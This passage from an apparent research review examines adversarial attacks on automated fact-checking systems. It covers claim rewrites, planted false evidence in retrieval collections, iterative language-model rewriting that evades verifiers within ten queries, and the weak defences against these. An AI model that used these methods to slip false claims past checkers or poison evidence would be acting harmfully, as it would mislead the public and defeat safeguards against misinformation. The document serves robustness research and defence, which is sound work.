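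The negated claim contains a spurious cue that points to the wrong label, so debiasing should help with it. The reworded claim contains no obvious cue, and a verifier that gets it wrong probably has trouble with unfamiliar sentences. Negation can also help a biased verifier. When a rule negates a claim that the evidence supports, the correct label becomes REFUTES, and a verifier that reacts to "not" gets it right. A single accuracy figure for all the rules therefore mixes claims where the shortcut hurts, helps or makes no difference.

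The attack that best fits the argument for debiasing adds trigger words to a claim. Liu and colleagues report that it works particularly well at changing a verifier's verdict from SUPPORTS to REFUTES while keeping the claim grammatical. We would expect this if the verifier had learned to associate certain words with falsehood.

Other edits target the retriever, and attackers can make them without access to the system. Rewriting FEVER claims in conversational language lowered one retriever's recall, the share of relevant pages it found, from 90% to 72%. Replacing "Harvard University" with "university" also makes the right page harder to find. Debiasing the verifier cannot fix this, because a verifier that never receives the page can at best answer NOT ENOUGH INFO.

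### Errors that are not the system's fault

An attack can also appear to succeed because the new claim is ungrammatical or has the wrong label. Thorne, Vlachos and colleagues, in *Evaluating adversarial attacks against multiple fact verification systems*, correct for this with a measure they call potency:

potency = share of valid claims × average over systems of (1 − score)

The score here is the FEVER score. They compared three attacks on the same six systems.

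| Claims | What the attacker uses | Average error | Valid claims | Potency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rewritten by hand-made rules | Training data | 63.2% | 89.5% | 56.5% |
| Rewritten by rules learned from a system's verdicts | Verdicts of one leading system | 57.8% | 62.5% | 36.2% |
| Paraphrased automatically | A dictionary and a translation model | 65.6% | 34.0% | 22.3% |
| Unedited | Nothing | 44.8% | 97.0% | 43.5% |

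Automatic paraphrasing caused the most errors, but two-thirds of its claims were invalid, so its potency was lower than that of unedited claims. The attacker who could see a system's verdicts also did worse than the one who had only studied the training data. Careful writing helped attackers more here than seeing the verdicts did, although the validity rates come from samples of about 100 claims per attack.

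The same problem affects recent attacks that use language models to rewrite claims fluently. *AtomEval* (Cen, 2026) argues that the usual metrics often count a rewrite as a successful attack even when it has changed the claim's meaning.

### Builders, breakers and fixers

*The Second Fact Extraction and VERification (FEVER2.0) Shared Task* (Thorne, Vlachos and colleagues, 2019) describes a three-round contest, held in 2019, in which attackers could see how well their attacks worked. Builders submitted fact-checking systems. Breakers then wrote up to 1,000 claims to defeat them, and could test 50 claims twice a day on eight systems and see the scores. Fixers received half of the breakers' claims to help them repair a system, and the organisers kept the other half for testing.

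Every system lost accuracy on the attack claims. DOMLIN had the highest FEVER score on ordinary claims, 68.5%, but scored 35.8% under attack. Papelo scored only 57.4% on ordinary claims but had the highest score under attack, 37.3%. Ordinary accuracy was therefore a poor guide to which system would resist attacks best. People with feedback made more potent attacks than fixed rules did. The qualifying breakers' potency ranged from 51.5% to 66.8%, compared with 49.7% for a set of hand-made rules like those above.

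The organisers also broke down the results by type of attack. The table gives the average share of correct verdicts, whether or not the evidence was right.

| What the claim requires | Number of claims | Correct verdicts |
|---|---|---|
| Comparing the sizes of regions through a chain of facts | 38 | 16.1% |
| Combining pages and reasoning about dates | 24 | 24.5% |
| Understanding substituted words | 71 | 29.1% |
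| Working out a date | 94 | 34.2% |
| Checking several facts joined in one claim | 50 | 42.5% |
| Combining several pages | 130 | 51.6% |

Most of these claims are hard for reasons unrelated to cues such as "did not". For example, an attacker might replace "in 2001" with "4 years before 2005", so that the system has to do the subtraction. Size comparisons may be an exception. The systems scored well below the 33% expected from guessing among three labels, so something about those claims consistently misled them, possibly a shortcut. But there were only 38 such claims and the systems differed widely, so the result is not enough to identify one.

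Retrieval failed too. On nine claims that paraphrased Wikipedia in words borrowed from other texts, the systems gave the correct verdict 43% of the time, but never with the correct evidence.

### Scores on Adversarial FEVER

Several debiasing papers use Adversarial FEVER to test whether their methods also resist attacks. The table combines results from the original CLEVER paper and later experiments in *Causal Walk*.

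| Method | Xu and colleagues | Zhang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| BERT without debiasing | 61.9% | 59.1% |
| CrossAug | 61.7% | not tested |
| Re-weighting by phrases | 64.5% | not tested |
| Product of experts | 67.2% | not tested |
| Product of experts with Dirichlet calibration | 67.0% | not tested |
| CLEVER | 68.3% | 59.9% |
| CICR | not tested | 61.9% |
| Causal Walk | not tested | 62.1% |

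Xu and colleagues used 766 claims, 402 of them labelled REFUTES, so always answering REFUTES would score 52.5%. The best method gets nearly a third of the claims wrong.

A score of 62% on 766 claims has a standard error of √(0.62 × 0.38 / 766), or about 1.75 points, so the margin of error is about 3.5 points either way. Comparing two methods on the same claims can be slightly more precise, because only the claims that exactly one method gets right affect the difference. If those make up 20% of the set, the margin for the difference is about 3.2 points. Averaging five training runs, as Xu and colleagues did, does not reduce this error, because every run uses the same claims.

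In their results, CLEVER's 6.4-point lead over BERT and the product of experts' 5.3-point lead are therefore probably real. CLEVER beats the product of experts by only about nine claims, too few to rank them. The 2.6-point gain from re-weighting is also within the margin. In the *Causal Walk* experiments, Causal Walk is two claims ahead of CICR and about 24 ahead of BERT. Even its lead over BERT is just inside the margin, so these results don't establish that any of the methods resists the attacks better than an ordinary verifier.

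The papers disagree most about CLEVER, which gains 6.4 points over BERT in one and 0.8 in the other. There are several possible reasons:

- The two papers trained CLEVER differently, and the later one reports no variation between runs, which also makes its result on ordinary FEVER claims uncertain.
- CLEVER's main experiment uses one piece of evidence per claim, while the later one joins all the evidence into a longer input.
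- The test sets may differ. Nearly all the percentages in *Causal Walk* fit a set of 787 claims and not one of 766.

Each team tested its own method against competitors, so neither comparison is neutral. The survey by Liu and colleagues overstates CLEVER's gain as "around 10 points". The original paper reports a relative improvement of 10.35%, which is 6.4 percentage points.

Some of that gain may come from correcting for the lean towards SUPPORTS in CLEVER's training data. This correction would help on any test set with more refuted claims, edited or not.

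The results also show that relying less on cues is not enough to resist adversarial attacks. In the same experiments, CrossAug gained 6.8 points on the symmetric set and calibrating the product of experts added 2.1, but neither improved results on Adversarial FEVER. Xu and colleagues offer the plausible explanation that debiasing methods target biases in claims and do not explicitly consider adversarial attacks.

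Improving a verifier's accuracy on ordinary claims did not make it more robust to adversarial ones either. Adding a graph network to CICR raised its accuracy on FEVER by eight points but lowered it on Adversarial FEVER by nearly three. GEAR, a graph-based verifier with no added defense, scored 86.6% on FEVER and 57.8% on the adversarial set.

Some of the test claims may also be invalid. Xu and colleagues cite the study that introduced potency as the source of the test set, and in that study between 34% and 89.5% of claims were valid, depending on the attack. Neither debiasing paper describes removing invalid claims, so even a perfect verifier might score well below 100%. Neither paper breaks down its scores by attack, so readers can't tell whether a method improved on the negated claims, where debiasing should help, or on the others.

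### Training on attack examples

Developers can also train a system directly on the attacks they want it to resist. They collect attack claims, label them correctly and add them to the training data. Sometimes they also add new components to the system for the skills needed to handle those attacks.

CUNLP, the only team to enter the fixers' round of FEVER 2.0, used its own attacks to guide its repairs. It added arithmetic rules for dates and a network for finding linked pages. Its score on the attack claims rose from 32.9% to 36.6%. Its ordinary FEVER score also rose, from 67.1% to 68.8%, whereas many debiasing methods lower performance on ordinary claims. The repaired system still did slightly worse under attack than Papelo had without any repair. The test included CUNLP's own attacks, so the gain against other people's attacks may have been smaller.

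Members of the team extended the approach in *DeSePtion* (Hidey et al., 2020). According to Liu and colleagues, the system handles claims that combine several facts by re-ranking candidate pages and predicting the evidence and the verdict together. A separate module handles reasoning about dates after the main prediction, and a fine-tuned BERT helps with ambiguous names and substituted words. These components address causes of error that subtracting a claim-only prediction does not remove. A later system, AdMIRaL, improved retrieval on the attack claims from *DeSePtion* by searching step by step and stopping when a logical proof had enough evidence.

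However, Liu and colleagues found defences for only 10 of the 38 attacks on claims in their survey, and most of those defences come from the system in *DeSePtion*. The size comparisons that defeated every system in FEVER 2.0 had no defence. Training on one kind of edit can also make a model worse at others, as Joshi and He found for counterfactual pairs, so developers need to test a system on attacks outside its training set before calling it more robust in general.

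### Small edits and language models

In *FACTEVAL*, Mamta and Cocarascu (2025) tested BERT and large language models with 17 kinds of small edit to claims. According to Liu and colleagues' summary, all the models remained vulnerable. Typing errors, phonetic misspellings and added tautologies were especially disruptive. The language models were vulnerable even though they had not been fine-tuned on FEVER and so had less opportunity to learn its particular cues, which the argument for debiasing might suggest would help them resist attacks.

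A tautology such as "and true is true" adds nothing to a claim, but it may distract a model even if it wasn't associated with either label in training. Misspellings change how a model splits a word into pieces, so the model may not recognise a name that any reader would. A spelling corrector would probably help more against misspellings than debiasing would.

The edits misled some language models more easily than others. Gemma 7B did best when the prompt contained no examples or only a few, while the attacks succeeded most often against Llama 3. Mistral did better when it wrote out its reasoning first. All of the models were vulnerable, which matters more than their ranking because they are small by current standards.

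More capable models also have trouble with numbers. In *NumPert*, Aarnes and Setty (2025) edited the numbers in claims and found that even leading proprietary models lost up to 62% of their accuracy under some edits. No model was robust to all of them. Some edits change the correct verdict, so a model fails if it overlooks the new number and keeps its old answer. Training on pairs like those in VitaminC, many of which differ only in a quantity, suits this problem better than removing cues from the claim. Because the weakness is in reading and arithmetic, newer models that are better at both could do better on such tests without any debiasing.

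### Why planted evidence is a different problem

A verifier can compare a claim with planted evidence correctly and still return the verdict the attacker wanted.

*Synthetic Disinformation Attacks on Automated Fact Verification Systems* (Du, Bosselut and Manning, 2022) studied two ways of poisoning the collection that a fact-checker searches. Liu and colleagues describe them as adding whole articles written by Grover, a disinformation generator, and adding a paraphrase of the claim to existing evidence. Accuracy fell further as the collection contained more false articles. Claims labelled NOT ENOUGH INFO were especially vulnerable, even though the share of false evidence was about the same as for refuted claims. This is probably because no genuine passage contradicted the planted one.

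Abdelnabi and Fritz later did more damage with a generator trained on only a tenth of the available data. Liu and colleagues explain that, with less training data, the generator wrote sentences that supported the claim more directly. The planted evidence therefore didn't need to be subtle. Abdelnabi and Fritz also tested hiding evidence by rewriting it. One system's retriever still returned 54.4% of the rewritten passages, but these no longer showed whether the claim was true, and verdicts changed to NOT ENOUGH INFO.

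The Magic Johnson example shows how debiasing could make planted evidence more effective. If an attacker plants the sentence about the Giants, a verifier that treats "did not" as a sign that a claim is false still rejects the false claim, if only by accident, while one that relies on the evidence accepts it. Debiasing removes this obstacle, though it is a weak one because the attacker can reword the claim to avoid the cue.

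The VitaminC results indirectly measure vulnerability to planted evidence. When Schuster, Fisch and Barzilay changed the evidence to contradict FEVER claims, adding VitaminC to the training data raised the share of changed verdicts from 64.6% to 90.9%. They counted this as an improvement, but if an attacker had made the same changes, these figures would be attack success rates, and the model trained with VitaminC would be more vulnerable.

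In practice, the false text also has to reach the verifier. If half of the altered passages reached it, the attack would succeed for about 32% of claims against the ordinary model and 45% against the one trained on VitaminC. To cancel that increase, another part of the system would have to block about 29% of the false passages that would otherwise reach the VitaminC model. These estimates are rough because the experiment replaced the original evidence, whereas planted text usually appears beside genuine text. The experiment also made true claims look false, while many attackers want to make false claims look true.

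Not every debiasing method should have this effect. If CLEVER subtracts the whole claim-only prediction, it predicts SUPPORTS whenever that label is more probable with the evidence than from the claim alone. Suppose the claim-only model gives the Johnson claim a SUPPORTS probability of 0.1, and planted text raises the probability with evidence to 0.4. An ordinary verifier predicts REFUTES, but CLEVER predicts SUPPORTS. For a false claim that looks true, with a claim-only probability of 0.87, planted text that raises the verifier's probability to 0.8 would fool the ordinary verifier but not CLEVER. Subtraction therefore makes claims that sound false more vulnerable to planted text and claims that sound true less vulnerable.

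Poor evidence can mislead a system even without an attacker. In *How Robust Are Automated Fact-Checking Systems?*, replacing retrieved passages with evidence chosen by human annotators raised accuracy by 14 to 22 points. Better control over which evidence reaches the verifier could therefore improve ordinary performance as well as security.

### Defences against planted evidence

Liu and colleagues surveyed 13 attacks on evidence and found defences for only two, and neither attack involves planting a falsehood. One of the two attacks adds relevant but neutral articles that crowd out useful ones. Quin+, a retriever that combines word matching with learned representations of meaning, counters this attack by ranking the useful articles higher, which also made verdicts more accurate.

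The other attack removes details from the evidence. Atanasova and colleagues' training on shortened passages counters it by teaching a verifier to answer NOT ENOUGH INFO when needed details are missing. That answer is correct for the evidence that remains, and much better than a false SUPPORTS, but it is also the result an attacker wants when hiding the evidence against a false claim.

A source check addresses planting more directly. It asks who wrote a passage, when it appeared and whether the source has been reliable before, none of which the verifier can learn from the text alone. An invented example shows how much this can matter. Suppose honest sources contain a supporting passage for 60% of true claims and 3% of false ones. Finding such a passage then multiplies the odds that the claim is true by 20. Now suppose attackers plant a supporting passage for 10% of all claims, true or false.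 The factor becomes

(0.10 + 0.90 × 0.60) / (0.10 + 0.90 × 0.03) ≈ 5

so the same sentence is only a quarter as informative. A check that removed 80% of the planted passages without removing genuine ones would bring the factor back up to about 12. A verifier trained on clean data has no reason to make this adjustment, however carefully it reads.

Checking sources against a strict list of trusted sites excludes genuine evidence from small or new sites. It can also admit planted evidence, because an attacker may be able to edit a page on a trusted site, as in the Wikipedia example that Abdelnabi and Fritz cite.

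Comparing sources makes an attack harder. Under the merging rule of Soleimani and colleagues, one supporting sentence among five is enough for SUPPORTS, so the attacker needs to plant only one. If the system required a majority of five separate sources, the attacker would need to plant three. A system can also report that credible sources conflict, as OpenFC does with its fourth label. A single planted passage might then prevent a clear verdict on a false claim, but it would not get the claim accepted.

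These calculations assume that the sources are independent. Five websites that copy one false article should count as one source, but an attacker with a text generator can produce many versions that do not look like copies. Comparison also requires genuine evidence. For an obscure claim there may be none, and every passage the system finds could be planted. Du, Bosselut and Manning found verifiers most vulnerable under these conditions.

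## Attackers who adapt to the defence

Adversarial FEVER is a static test for CLEVER, because its attack rules date from 2019, four years before CLEVER, and so were not designed to defeat it. An adaptive attacker knows the defended model, or can at least query it, and tailors the attack to it. People who want a false claim to pass have reason to do this, since they can try different wordings and keep those that succeed.

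### Average and worst-case accuracy

Suppose a tester prepares K rewrites of each of N claims without changing the correct verdicts. Let c_ik be 1 if the verifier is right about rewrite k of claim i, and 0 if it is wrong. Then

average accuracy = (1/N) Σ_i (1/K) Σ_k c_ik

worst-case accuracy = (1/N) Σ_i min_k c_ik

A static test usually reports average accuracy across rewrites. Worst-case accuracy counts a claim as correct only if the verifier gets every rewrite of it right. This is the relevant measure when an attacker can choose the most effective rewrite for each claim.

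If each of three independent rewrites fools a model 20% of the time, the model's average accuracy on the rewrites is 80%. It gets all three right for 0.8³ = 51.2% of claims, so an attacker who can try all three succeeds on 48.8%. With ten independent rewrites, the attacker succeeds on 89%.

In practice, the success of one rewrite is rarely independent of the success of another. If an attacker can try three rewrites of each claim, and each makes the model misjudge 20% of claims, the attacker's overall success depends on how much those claims overlap. If all three rewrites work on the same claims, the attacker succeeds on only 20%. If each works on a different 20%, the attacker succeeds on 60%. Average accuracy across the rewrites is 80% in both cases, so it is a poor guide to worst-case accuracy.

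A defence can raise average accuracy while lowering worst-case accuracy. Suppose all three rewrites fool an ordinary verifier on the same 20% of claims, while each fools a defended verifier on a separate 15%. The defence raises average accuracy from 80% to 85% but lowers worst-case accuracy from 80% to 55%.

Nobody can try every acceptable rewrite of a claim, so a model's accuracy under an attack is only an upper limit on its worst-case accuracy. A model that withstands one attack may still fail against a better one.

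### The rule that defences need adaptive tests

This rule comes largely from research on image classifiers. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) defeated thirteen defences whose developers had already tried to test them against adaptive attacks. They concluded that such testing cannot be fully automated, because each attack has to be tailored to the defence. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) restated the rule for language models and broke twelve defences against jailbreaks and planted instructions, most of them with attack success rates above 90%.

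Fact-checking research has mostly not followed this rule. In the survey by Liu and colleagues, the table of defences pairs every debiasing method with a fixed test set (a symmetric version of FEVER or PolitiHop, or Adversarial FEVER), so the gains reported for re-weighting, subtraction and causal adjustment all come from static tests. The survey also describes attacks by people with full access to the verifier as underexplored. It appeared in 2025 and leaves out neighbouring tasks such as natural language inference, so adaptive tests of debiased verifiers may exist that it doesn't cover.

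### What an adaptive test would measure

The tester should search for rewrites that fool the defended verifier. Reusing rewrites that fooled an undefended BERT only shows whether the old attack still works. The tester should allow the same number of attempts against the defended and undefended verifiers, and people should check that the rewrites don't change the correct verdict, for the same reason that Thorne and colleagues introduced potency. The rest of the test depends on how the defence works.

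Re-weighting and products of experts correct only for cues that the claim-only model picks up. Cues in the evidence keep their influence during training, as do cues that depend on both the claim and the evidence, such as the number of words they share. Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues found that protection against one kind of cue may not carry over to another. An adaptive test would include both types of cue that the claim-only model misses and score each claim by the rewrite that the defended verifier handles worst.

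Dual adversarial debiasing trains the verifier against two small classifiers whose only input is averages of word vectors. Even if both classifiers fail to detect the cue, the verifier's representations may still contain it. The tester should therefore freeze the finished verifier and train new, stronger classifiers on its representations, then check whether edits to any remaining cue change the verdict.

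CLEVER needs to be tested against edits that change the claim-only probability it subtracts. With α = 1, it accepts a claim when the probability of SUPPORTS with the evidence, s, exceeds the probability from the claim alone, b. An edit can therefore change the verdict by changing b, even if s stays the same. The table shows an invented case in which the evidence refutes the claim.

| Wording | s | b | Ordinary verifier | CLEVER |
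|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original false claim | 0.30 | 0.55 | REFUTES | REFUTES |
| Reworded false claim | 0.30 | 0.25 | REFUTES | SUPPORTS |

The false claim passes because it now sounds less believable. An edit that lowers b will often lower s too, since both networks learned from the same claims. The size of this weakness is therefore unknown. A tester could measure it by recording s and b for every rewrite and counting the verdicts that flip because of b alone. Adversarial FEVER is unlikely to reveal this weakness, because it was written for verifiers that have no b.

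A tester could probe Causal Walk by keeping the decisive sentence and varying the sentences around it. If the paths the model relies on then move away from that sentence and the verdict changes, the path is a weak point.

Counterfactual training needs to be tested on types of edit that its training pairs leave out. Joshi and He's model trained on insertions, for example, did worse on negations than a model with ordinary training. An attacker who could choose the type of edit would choose negation, so the lowest score across edit types is more informative than the average. Even the lowest score may still overstate robustness, since the attacker could choose a different type of edit for each claim.

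### People who write claims to mislead

Several debiasing methods have made modest gains on FM2, a dataset built from a game. In *Fool Me Twice*, Eisenschlos, Dhingra and colleagues (2021) asked Google employees to write claims that would mislead other players. Each writer received a Wikipedia page, marked one or two passages as evidence, and wrote a true or false claim about them. Other players then saw two claims and had to pick the false one before time ran out.

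The scoring discouraged both easy and impossible claims. A player could win up to 120 points, but lost some with each piece of evidence requested and as time passed. If the player answered correctly, the claim's writer received the lost points. If the player answered wrongly, neither got any points. Writers therefore did best with claims that other players could solve only slowly, whereas a propagandist would prefer that nobody solved them.

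The writers were adapting to other people and to a search tool, not to a live verifier. They saw which passages a simple search program would retrieve for their claim, with the matching words highlighted, so they could reword the claim to share fewer words with the evidence.

The game produced 12,968 claims. The table compares BERT's accuracy on them with its accuracy on FEVER's SUPPORTS and REFUTES claims. The hard claims are those a claim-only model gets wrong.

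| Test | Fool Me Twice | FEVER |
|---|---|---|
| Claim alone | 61.9% | 79.1% |
| Claim and correct evidence | 78.1% | 93.3% |
| Claim and correct evidence, hard claims only | 66.4% | 79.3% |

The wording of the claims revealed less about their labels than in FEVER, and the claims were also harder to check with the evidence. Part of the difference may be due to training data, because the game supplied only 10,419 training claims and FEVER supplies many times more. The relevant passages were also harder to find. The search program that the claim writers had seen returned 28.3% of them in its top ten results, compared with 53.2% for FEVER. The gap was much smaller for a newer retriever based on learned representations, which found 51.0% for the game's claims and 58.7% for FEVER's.

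Eisenschlos and colleagues examined fifty claims that misled both the players and the models. About a quarter required reasoning about time, and another quarter other reasoning, such as arithmetic or applying a definition. Paraphrase accounted for 22%, and 16% steered the search towards a related but useless passage. As in FEVER 2.0, most of the ways people found to mislead had little to do with phrases such as "did not".

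Lee and colleagues tested debiased verifiers on this fixed set of claims. The people who wrote the claims had never seen those verifiers, so they could not look for their particular weaknesses.

### Repeated rounds of attack and retraining

One round of attack shows where a verifier fails now, but not whether a repaired version will withstand new attacks. *Adversarial NLI* (Nie, Williams and colleagues, 2020) tested this for natural language inference over three rounds. In each round, people wrote sentences to mislead a model and saw its answer immediately. Other people checked the successful examples, which were then added to the training data for a stronger model. That model became the target in the next round. People still found errors in each new model.

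Eisenschlos and colleagues point out that the writers in that project saw only one piece of evidence, so they could not exploit weaknesses in retrieval. FEVER 2.0 included retrieval but ended after one round of repairs. A debiased verifier would need several rounds, because its developers could otherwise mistake the removal of one weakness for general robustness. The repairs are working if attackers need more attempts to fool the verifier each round, but if the number stays the same, the attackers are moving to new weaknesses.

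### Attackers that learn from replies

Programs can also search for a rewrite that fools the classifier. *Attacking Misinformation Detection Using Adversarial Examples Generated by Language Models* (Przybyła, McGill and Saggion, 2024) describes one such attack, TREPAT. A language model rephrases the text, and the program either submits the new versions whole or breaks them into small changes and combines those. After each attempt, the classifier's score shows whether the change helped.

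The attacks were limited to 50 attempts per text. On the fact-checking task, submitting whole rephrasings changed BERT's verdict for 64.4% of examples, and combining small changes did so for 44.4%. BERT-ATTACK, an older method that replaces single words, did so for 30.9%. Larger language models were not consistently more robust than BERT.

These figures probably overstate what someone could do by editing only the claim, because the classifier's input combined the claim and the evidence, and TREPAT could rephrase either. Some rewrites may also have changed the correct verdict. Human judges thought TREPAT's small changes preserved meaning better than the strongest older method's in 66% of the fact-checking pairs where they had a preference, but this compares two attacks and does not show how many rewrites were valid.

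An attacker can also learn from its attacks on earlier texts. Przybyła and colleagues describe an earlier system, XARELLO, that makes many practice attacks on a classifier to learn which changes tend to work, and then needs far fewer attempts on a new text. They note that this approach may fail if the developers update the classifier often, so regular retraining could have some value even when each new version is no more robust than the last.

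In *Agentic Adversarial Rewriting Exposes Architectural Vulnerabilities in Black-Box NLP Pipelines*, Bethany, Choo and colleagues (2026) give the attacker much less information. The attacker can make only ten attempts per claim and learns only whether the system judged the claim true or false. One language model rewrites the claim, and another revises the rewriting instructions after each failure. Automatic checks reject rewrites that change the meaning or read badly.

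The attack succeeded on 19.95% to 40.34% of claims against modern systems built on language models. Without the repeated revisions, it still succeeded on 14.55% to 35.92%. Ten independent attempts, each with a 14.55% chance of success, would succeed on 79% of claims, so the attempts were evidently far from independent, and the attacker found no successful rewrite for many claims. Attacks that replace words or characters succeeded on at most 3.90%, although they were at a disadvantage because they need probabilities and had to be developed on a substitute model.

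An older system with a fixed, word-based search failed on 97.02% of claims. Bethany and colleagues associate vulnerability with the type of retrieval, how closely a system links retrieval to its judgement, and its accuracy on ordinary claims, but four systems are too few to separate these factors. *CAMOUFLAGE* (2025) describes another attack that rewrites claims with a language model and reports an average success rate of 46.92%.

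Bethany and colleagues then built a defence from the patterns they saw in successful rewrites, such as hedging and complicated sentences. It reduced the evasion rate by up to 65.18%. This is encouraging, but a defence built from an attack's patterns has an advantage against that attack. The evidence would be stronger if the reduction held after the attacker had another ten attempts per claim against the defence and time to find new patterns.

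### Attacks on systems that search for evidence

Two studies from 2026 test attacks on systems that do much more than classify a claim and a passage. In *DECEIVE-AFC*, Ou, Chen and colleagues (2026) edited claims given to three fact-checkers that search the web, and the most affected system's accuracy fell from 78.7% to 53.7%. They suggest training on edited claims and checking search queries and sources during the fact-checking process, but test neither defence.

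In *FACT2FICTION*, He, Li and colleagues (2026) planted false passages among the evidence available to two fact-checking systems that divide a claim into smaller questions. This reversed 42.4% of one system's correct verdicts and 46.0% of the other's. The planted text amounted to 1% of the genuine evidence, or about eight passages per claim.

They tested defences, and the results show why the choice of attack matters. The table gives the share of correct verdicts reversed by their attack and by an older one, PoisonedRAG.

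| Defence | PoisonedRAG, DEFAME | PoisonedRAG, InFact | Fact2Fiction, DEFAME | Fact2Fiction, InFact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 33.5% | 35.8% | 42.4% | 46.0% |
| Rewording the claim before checking it | 34.2% | 35.4% | 39.4% | 39.4% |
| Filtering out tightly clustered passages | 10.0% | 13.9% | 26.0% | 26.6% |

PoisonedRAG's passages are known to resemble one another more than genuine evidence does, and the filter relies on this. It cut PoisonedRAG's success by 61% to 70%, but the newer attack's by only about 40%. He and colleagues think the filter did worse there because the newer attack's passages answer different questions and so vary more. That variety seems to be a by-product of the attack's design, so an attacker who set out to avoid the filter might do better. A third defence looks for unnatural text, but the planted passages read much like genuine ones, so it had little to detect.

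These studies show that modern fact-checkers are vulnerable to determined attackers. None of the systems used the debiasing methods described in earlier sections, so the results don't show whether debiasing would have reduced or increased the damage.

### Would real propagandists do this?

One objection to worst-case accuracy is that it is too strict a standard, because most people who spread false claims have few attempts and little technical skill. This objection has some merit. Przybyła and colleagues estimate that social media sites allow between 10 and 100 posts a day. Their program, TREPAT, also needs a numerical score, such as "27% credible", while users normally see only whether a site has accepted or rejected their post. The researchers chose this requirement partly to make TREPAT more useful to defenders than to attackers.

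The attack by Bethany and colleagues weakens the argument about access because it needs only ten yes-or-no replies. It also requires less skill, since a language model does the rewriting. Most claims still failed to get past the modern systems.

Limits on queries also matter less if the attacker can develop claims on another system. Ou and colleagues developed their claims on a stand-in system, where 36.6% succeeded, and then used them on three other systems, where between 18.8% and 31.4% succeeded. Hiding the real system therefore made the attack less effective but did not stop it. If a verifier's developers have released it, anyone can download a copy and query it without limit.

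Propagandists may not need a particular claim to pass. Suppose an attacker has ten false claims that serve the same purpose, and a 20% chance of finding a successful rewrite for each. If the claims are independent, there is an 89% chance that at least one passes. However, a rewrite full of qualifications and indirect references may get past the system but persuade nobody. The studies check whether rewrites keep their meaning and remain readable, but not whether people still believe or share them.

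How much worst-case accuracy matters depends on how the model is used. A newsroom that sorts claims for human checkers mostly faces claims that nobody has tuned against its software, so average accuracy is a reasonable guide. Worst-case accuracy matters more for a platform that automatically approves posts, because attackers have a motive to fool it and can see whether each attempt worked. Reporting accuracy after one, ten and unlimited attempts would let readers choose the figure that matches their situation.

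### What certified robustness could add

Certified robustness methods try to prove that a verifier is robust, whereas attacks can only reveal its weaknesses. A certificate guarantees that the verdict stays the same for every edit in a defined set, such as every replacement of words with listed synonyms. The share of claims that a verifier both gets right and can certify is a lower limit on its worst-case accuracy for that set. If this share is 40% and the best known attack leaves accuracy at 65%, worst-case accuracy is between 40% and 65%.

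Checking every edit separately is usually impractical, because even a ten-word claim with five options for each word has almost ten million versions. Bethany and colleagues list randomised smoothing as the usual alternative. This method takes a vote over the model's predictions on many randomly altered copies of the input.

In a simple version, each copy shows only three of a claim's ten words. Any given word appears in 30% of the copies, so changing it can affect at most 30% of the votes. If 85% of the votes are REFUTES, at least 55% will still be REFUTES after any one-word change, so the verdict cannot change. In practice, the program samples the copies, so the guarantee holds with a chosen level of confidence. The chance that a copy shows neither of two changed words is (8 × 7 × 6) / (10 × 9 × 8), or 47%, so changing two words can affect 53% of the votes, and the verdict is no longer guaranteed.

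This example also shows why the method is poorly suited to fact-checking. Most claims are short, and three words are rarely enough to check one. More seriously, the guarantee covers every replacement, including those that should change the verdict. If the verifier certifies its verdict on "Magic Johnson played 13 seasons for the Lakers", it must give the same verdict when someone changes 13 to 3, which is the kind of error VitaminC's training pairs are meant to prevent.

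The set of edits must therefore contain only changes that preserve the correct verdict. Lists of synonyms come close, although a synonym that is harmless in one claim can change the facts in another. Within such a set, a certificate would be valuable for debiasing research because it could show that a defended verifier has a higher guaranteed accuracy than an ordinary one, and no later attack within the set could overturn that result.

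A certificate of this kind would not cover the sentence-level rewrites that Bethany and colleagues found most effective against modern systems, because nobody can list all the ways to restate a claim. It also normally assumes that the evidence stays fixed. In a full system, replacing one word can change which passages the search returns, and an attacker can plant new passages, so the verifier's guarantee may hold while the system reaches the wrong verdict.
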